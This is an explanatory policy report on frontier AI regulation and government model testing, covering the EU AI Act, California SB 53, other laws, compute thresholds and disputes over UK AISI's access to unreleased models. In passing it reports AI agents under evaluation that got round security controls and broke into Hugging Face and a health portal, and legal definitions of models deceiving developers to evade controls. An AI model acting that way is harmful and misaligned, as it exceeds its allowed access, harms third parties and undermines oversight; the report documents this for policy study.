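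Ropes & Gray note that foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, since giving a model to an American intelligence agency could cause trouble with their own governments. The framework could therefore become normal practice among American companies while foreign competitors stay out.

### What the public is told

This system gives the public almost no information. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not provide for a public list of covered models or a summary of test results. A hospital choosing an AI product therefore has no official way to find out whether the NSA has designated the product's model or what the agency found. The main exception is the tenth incident practice, which encourages companies to share information publicly.

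The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting the results of high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". People outside the framework must rely mostly on such faith while it remains unpublished.

CAISI could fill part of this gap, but its freedom to publish came into question soon after the order. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let it publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The centre later published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so the results did not embarrass any American company or put the centre's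 agreements at risk. In 2024, under its original name, the centre had also published findings on unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

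## Which laws require developers to publish or report safety information?

The European Union, California and South Korea have laws in force that require developers of very large models to document how they manage severe risks. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these four laws requires developers to let AISI or any other government institute test a model before release.

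Whether the laws cover a model depends largely on how much computing power was used to train it. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year fell below California's threshold.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Any developer that puts one on the EU market must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

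A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed that threshold or will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

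The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by red teaming. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Following the Code is voluntary, but it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't follow it must prove compliance by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

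Under that chapter, a company first writes a safety framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework has to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people.

The company then prepares a report on the model itself, covering its test results, its safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must submit this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and finish the full report up to 15 working days later. The office doesn't have to approve either version before launch. A company can therefore meet the deadline by submitting the report on the morning of the launch, which leaves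 officials no time to act on it before customers have the model.

The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe enough, or the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. This is stronger than the Seoul commitments, which include outside evaluation only "as appropriate". AISI could probably serve as the evaluator, but so could a private company.

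The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of the framework and the model report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### Which incidents does the EU want to hear about?

The Code sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

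| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. This makes it unclear whether the definition covers a case in which an agent breaks into someone's computers during a test but does little damage.

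*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes two incidents involving OpenAI. The first affected RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May 2026, and OpenAI did not report it. The second was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, and OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the Act's reporting duty may partly explain how OpenAI handled the incidents. It wants officials to interpret the duty in light of its purpose and to give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

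That interpretation seems right for near misses, since an agent that got into a health portal without doing damage could do serious harm next time. But a company facing a large fine is entitled to know in advance what it must report, so written guidance from the AI Office would be better than a broad reading after an incident.

### Who signed the Code, and what changed in August 2026

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. The Act still binds companies that did not sign if they release models in the EU.

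For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. The power to evaluate models is closer to compulsory government testing than anything in the other laws, but the Commission would use it to investigate a model, not to approve it for release. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

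In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would mainly delay the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the safety duties on systemic-risk models or the August 2026 date for enforcing them.

### What California requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits that was in an earlier draft.

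*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the demanding duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, they explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their models internally. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

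SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. A system card containing all this information meets the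 requirement. A large developer that published its model card weeks after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law if the model was above the threshold.

Under SB 53, deployment can come before general release. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Lending a model to AISI for testing therefore doesn't require a transparency report, but giving it to a power company to search its own network for weaknesses probably does. In the sample timeline for the US executive order, a model above California's threshold would probably have needed its report by the day trusted partners received the model, two weeks before general release.

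Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Seoul commitments have a similar exception for commercial secrets, but in California a state lawyer could later compare the two versions.

### What California hears in confidence

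SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public records law.

Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

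The law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If foreign spies copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the law. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

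The first major test of this definition came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of agents had coordinated, got round security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

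Employees are another source of information. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against staff who handle critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A researcher whose work was unrelated to safety wouldn't qualify for these protections, though California's general whistleblower law might still apply.

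### How strong is enforcement in California?

Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller developers have duties under the law but face no fine under it for violating them.

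The most useful part of SB 53 may be that a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework, or for making a materially misleading statement about following it. California's attorney general could therefore go to court over a dispute like the one about Google and the Seoul commitments. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "consider appropriate external input" is much easier to keep than a commitment to give outside testers four weeks with every model.

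GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published first by the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53's overall approach. It argues that legislating too soon may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later by letting companies design their own safety practices and giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. The law is weaker on verification. The state receives documents and incident reports, and whistleblowers are protected, but the state has no power to run tests on a model.

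In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. These are only proposals, but Newsom had already signed two related laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

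### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it closer to the California law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

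New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline helps if other companies face the same danger, but the first report will probably contain little more than the fact that something happened. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections found in most similar regimes.

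Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It covers the same broad subjects of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the AI industry or regulates particular uses. It also requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the Act does not require them to publish anything comparable to a system card. The threshold for these duties is 10^26 operations, along with further criteria set by the ministry.

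The Korean penalties are very small. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign developer must appoint a representative in Korea, which gives the ministry someone to contact.

### Could Congress override the state laws?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode these state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution already prevents the state from regulating.

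The latest attempt in Congress is a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors have not formally introduced. Newsweek reports that, for three years after enactment, it would block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Its effect would depend largely on what counted as regulating development. A duty to test a model during training would clearly be at risk, while a duty to publish a report on release day might be easier to defend. The draft would also set up a federal framework, so the public would not necessarily learn less.

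SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's, provided California has designated it. The standard can be a law, regulation or guidance document, but it must be at least as strict as California's own rules. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to follow it breaks California law. A federal standard that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become enforceable in California against a developer that opted for it.

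### Do the thresholds still catch the strongest models?

Compute thresholds are popular with lawmakers because a developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training begins. They also leave out small companies and university laboratories, which cannot afford such large training runs. But they will keep covering the most capable models only if training those models continues to take more computing power than the threshold.

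Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to doubt this in a post of 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in training methods.

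SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) or other material modification. Kaplan's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on Twitter reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the figure had covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, many of these models might have exceeded the law's threshold. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore seem to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

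The EU counts computing that is meant to improve the model before release, and names the generation of synthetic training data as an example. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a large developer that has already trained one model above 10^26 operations now builds a cheaper one for release in February 2027, and upgrades it that summer:

| Stage | Operations | EU running total | California running total |
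|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25, if synthetic data does not count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning for the summer upgrade | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The model is at eight times the EU threshold when it is released in February. If the developer launches it in the EU, it must notify the Commission and evaluate the model. If the developer has also signed the Code, it must send the AI Office a model report and arrange independent testing unless an exception applies.

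In California the same model is below SB 53's threshold, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it or cover it in its published framework. The law encourages but does not require the developer to report critical safety incidents involving the model. Its prohibition on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models. The developer would probably publish a system card anyway, as the leading companies usually do, but the attorney general could not use SB 53 to penalise it for leaving out an alarming test result.

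Some whistleblower protection would remain, because that part of the law refers to "foundation models", a broader category with no compute threshold. The developer's larger model already makes it a frontier developer, so its safety staff would be protected if they reported a catastrophic danger from the smaller one. They would not have this protection if the company had never trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

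The summer upgrade takes total training compute over 10^26 operations under either method of counting. If the upgrade amounts to a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys it. New York's duties would also begin to apply, and South Korea's might, depending on the ministry's other criteria. But if the developer instead used better methods to train a replacement from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, only those operations would count, and the replacement would be exempt even if it were more capable than the upgrade.

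Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model is above the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of training compute, commented on the LessWrong post that he had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the first Claude Opus 4 models. After Anthropic's disclosure, he thought several of them had probably used less than 10^26. He also guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more, which would keep the company within SB 53. The public would have had to rely on Anthropic to know whether it owed a transparency report for a particular model.

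The California Department of Technology must review the threshold and recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell early on that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature would have to pass any changes to the law.

The simplest change would be to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. This would bring in many weaker and older models, but the $500 million revenue test would still protect small companies from most of the work. If training methods keep improving, though, a frontier model could eventually need fewer operations than that. The EU is better prepared for this because the Commission can designate a smaller model.

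Laws could use a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text after pretraining, instead of compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use loss to set shared limits on development. Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. A law based on loss would have treated Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet almost alike because their losses were nearly the same, although they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities.

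Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model's capabilities with measures of how well it could evade monitoring and how much of the company's research AI carries out. This approach relates more directly to the risks these laws are meant to address, but someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law applies. A sensible compromise would be to use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to decide which ones carry the heavier duties.

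### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Document | Deadline | Audience | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission, and placed on the EU market | Safety framework and model report | Framework two weeks before release; report by release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim version | AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
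| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving such a model | Incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework (large developers) and transparency report | Framework reviewed yearly; report by deployment | The public | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
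| California SB 53 | Internal use of such a model by a large developer | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | As above |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving such a model | Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in an emergency | As above |
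| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency report and incident reports | Transparency report by deployment; incidents within 72 hours | The public for the first two; the state for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus the ministry's criteria | Results of risk management | Not tied to release | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order; no fines in at least the first year |

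## How do institutes work together, and who sees a model first?

None of these laws settles which government sees a new model first, or whether one government can rely on another's tests. Government testers can compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), but the network cannot require a developer to hand over a model or publish anything. Early access depends on the developers, and in 2026 the US government intervened more than once to limit who could receive it.

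### The international network

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

The network took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. This doesn't explain why the network dropped "safety", but the UK and the United States had both removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year.

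A focus on measurement may also help governments with different politics stay in the same group. The United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Kenya or France can agree on how to count an agent's failures without sharing those aims.

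### Three joint tests

Members have published three joint exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the February 2025 exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Members learned from this exercise and the first, in November 2024, that small changes in method can greatly affect the results.

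The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the main aim was to improve testing methods, so it identifies the models only by letter. It does not describe any of them as unreleased.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and about 1,200 software tools the agents could use. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Speakers of each language then checked the judgements.

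The agents behaved safely only about 40% of the time in English, slightly more often than in the other languages overall, though English did worse in some cases. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only about 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, where the models only held conversations. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and topics, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model that refuses unsafe requests in a chat may still leak a customer's details once it has tools.

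The judge models were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human checkers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the models were more lenient than the checkers. An institute that relied on such a judge would probably report agents as safer than they are.

The UK led the cybersecurity work. Together with Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two public hacking benchmarks on two open models. Each team started from the same settings and then varied some of them. One model performed worse when the teams made its answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the test software affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so their scores may be too low.

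Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but AISI has since found that newer models can need far more. If two institutes had agreed on 2.5 million tokens in 2025 and kept to it, their results would now be comparable but wrong.

It is unclear whether the United States took part. AISI's list of nine participants omits it, while Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries.

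### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight practices on which its members agreed. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they amount to the following advice for evaluators:

- Decide what a test is for before building it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- Choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its normal performance, and set up the test to match.
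- Check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Explain the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
- Estimate the uncertainty, and make the conditions realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

This advice is sensible and would make results from two countries much easier to compare. But it is addressed to evaluators, and it doesn't cover how much time or what access a developer should give them.

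Members had not agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first when time and money are short, how much to share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

Three institutes have since published their own answers, listed in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. France's advised starting with light tests and asking which results would change a decision. Canada's argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding details such as dangerous datasets and jailbreaks.

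The network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document, NAAIMES (2026), covers only automated evaluations, not expert red teaming or uplift studies. In these evaluations, another model often marks the answers, and this step frequently went wrong in the agent exercise.

### Which institutes get models early?

Only the UK and US institutes have well-documented access to unreleased frontier models. The other institutes' public work is mostly research and guidance. Singapore has designed and led joint tests. Japan helped lead the language exercise, then translated tasks for the agent exercise and checked the results. South Korea did similar work and also ran the tests with different settings, while France wrote new tasks. Any of these institutes may have a private arrangement with a developer, but the network's published exercises did not require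 one.

This work can still find problems that testers with early access would miss. For example, an American tester who had an unreleased model for a month might never discover that its safeguards fail in Korean.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any member, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that companies are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. AISI cannot demand anything or fine anyone, which probably helps to explain why companies have shown it so much. But voluntary access can also end quickly.

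### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. RUSI reports that the letter required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside of the United States", including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer, including Americans. Establishing each user's nationality overnight would have been very hard, and a mistake could have broken the law. The directive was mandatory, unlike the executive order signed ten days earlier.

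Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Commerce Department was worried users could get round the models' safeguards. This is a real risk but an odd reason for excluding only foreigners, since American criminals can use jailbreaks too.

The restrictions were temporary. Read literally, they would have excluded most of AISI's staff, but AISI was running Mythos 5 again by late July, in the tests that went wrong.

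The episode still mattered abroad because it showed that an ally could lose access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects such shocks to push governments towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones. A British group that includes BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. If other countries switch to Chinese open-weight models instead, the US government will have less influence over what they use.

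In late June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

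### The dispute of September 2026

Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The company said that only US organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release.

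Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, the same week. So either there was no general block on British testing yet, or US testers had already finished with Astra. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not explain why it had left AISI out or connect the decision with AISI's July findings about Mythos 5.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy "with every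 new frontier model".

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (*The Straits Times*, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

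Some of this is well established, but much of it comes from people who would not give their names:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access, and Anthropic said that only US organisations had the model |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back | *Politico*'s report, which an unnamed British official confirmed to Bloomberg |
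| The purpose was to secure US systems first | One unnamed US official |
| AISI missed Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | An inference from *Politico*'s report; neither company confirmed it |
| The White House reversed its decision | *The Telegraph*'s report; the next day Narayan told Parliament about talks "to retain access" and said AISI was testing the latest models |

Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model that AISI is confirmed to have missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats the launches of 22 September as a second case, but the companies had not answered questions before publication. Mythos 5.1 was not available to British customers, so missing it put the British public at less risk than missing a model that anyone in the country could use.

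It is also unclear how binding the request was. Butcher calls it an order and a ban, while Stan and The Straits Times describe a request, which the companies would have been legally free to refuse. But after the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic knew that a request could become an order.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The first report that access was back came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

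Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times reports whether AISI must still wait for US testers to finish. If it must, it could formally have access before release but too little time to test the model. If AISI counted as a trusted partner in the earlier sample timeline for the US executive order, it would have ten working days before general release, half the 20 in the EU code.

### What happens if every government wants to go first?

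The American case for seeing a model first is reasonable up to a point. If a model can break into a common type of server, a government will want to protect its own servers before more people get the model. Waiting does Britain little harm if the developer also delays the release. But if the developer releases the model as soon as the US review ends, British officials would learn of the problem at the same time as everyone else.

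Other governments could make the same argument. Suppose three of them each want four weeks with a model:

| Arrangement | Total time before release | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, with full tests | 12 weeks | A long delay for the developer |
| One after another, in a six-week period | 6 weeks | Only two weeks for each government |
| All at once | 4 weeks | No government goes first, and the developer must support three teams |
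| One government tests and the others accept the results | 4 weeks | Two governments depend on a test they did not run |

Developers are unlikely to accept 12 weeks of testing. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later, so the last government would have been finishing its tests of one model as the company launched the next. A six-week period is more realistic, but two weeks would not be enough for the full expert red teaming that AISI would want after a large jump in capability.

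When governments test a model one after another and the first shares its results, the next can skip the routine work and try to break the fixes. But a government that insists on going first for security reasons may not be willing to share what it found.

Institutes can avoid most of the delay by testing a model at the same time. The joint US and UK tests of late 2024 showed that this can work, so the obstacle in September 2026 was political rather than technical.

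The last arrangement in the table is mutual recognition. Drug regulators in the United States and the EU already accept each other's factory inspections, so a manufacturer doesn't have to show the same production line to two sets of inspectors. For AI, a government might accept the results of AISI's hacking tests on a model instead of running the same tasks again. It could use the time saved to test something AISI had not covered, such as fraud in its own language.

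The network has done some of the groundwork for institutes to accept each other's results, which they can't do without knowing how the testers got them. Its guidance is meant to make evaluations easier to compare. Several national institutes also use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But the network's published practices do not commit any member to accepting another's findings.

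There are good reasons to be careful about adopting mutual recognition. The US and UK institutes disagreed in 2024 about how good OpenAI's o1 was at hacking. Under mutual recognition there would have been only one answer, and nobody would have known it was doubtful. Governments would also have to trust each other's motives. CAISI is supposed to protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad, so a foreign minister might hesitate to accept its word that an American model is safe.

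Secrecy is a further obstacle. The US threshold for a covered model is classified, and other governments can hardly recognise a test they aren't allowed to see. AISI's confidential agreements with developers could cause a similar problem if they prevent it from sharing results with other governments.

Partial recognition would avoid the worst of these problems. Institutes could share the routine automated tests, which are the easiest to standardise, and each repeat the few tests whose results would matter most to a decision about release. The developer would have to agree at the start that its testers could exchange results. The EU's Code of Practice, which already calls for independent evaluators, is one place to try this. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact could be another.

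RUSI argues that shared access standards would help the companies too. A developer negotiating alone with a powerful government has little room to refuse, particularly if that government has just labelled it a supply-chain risk. With a common standard, it could point to terms that competitors and other governments had also accepted.

The United States has the least to gain from such a standard, because most of the leading developers are American and it can already see their models first. One practical reason for it to cooperate is that CAISI is short of staff and computing power, and AISI could take on part of its work.

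## How much of what institutes find reaches the public?

The public has seen detailed results for only some of the 30 or more models that AISI has tested. Findings appear in AISI's own posts and papers, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in developers' system cards and occasionally in answers to MPs. There is no complete public list of AISI's tests. If AISI has published nothing about a model, it may have found nothing, found something it could not discuss, or never had access to it.

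### Where AISI's findings appear

AISI's posts give the most detail, but by the end of March 2026 AISI had named only five closed models in their titles and summaries: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1, and three later Claude models that shared one post. Other posts give some models' scores as comparisons, so a reader could find more than five by reading the posts in full. AISI named no models in titles or summaries between 18 December 2024 and 26 November 2025.

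AISI has published more since then. Its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. Earlier that month AISI had given Mythos Preview 73%. The two averages probably cover different sets of tasks, so the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse.

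By late October, the titles and summaries had mentioned nine closed models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, and three Chinese open-weight models. None were from Google, Meta or xAI, although AISI has tested Google's models.

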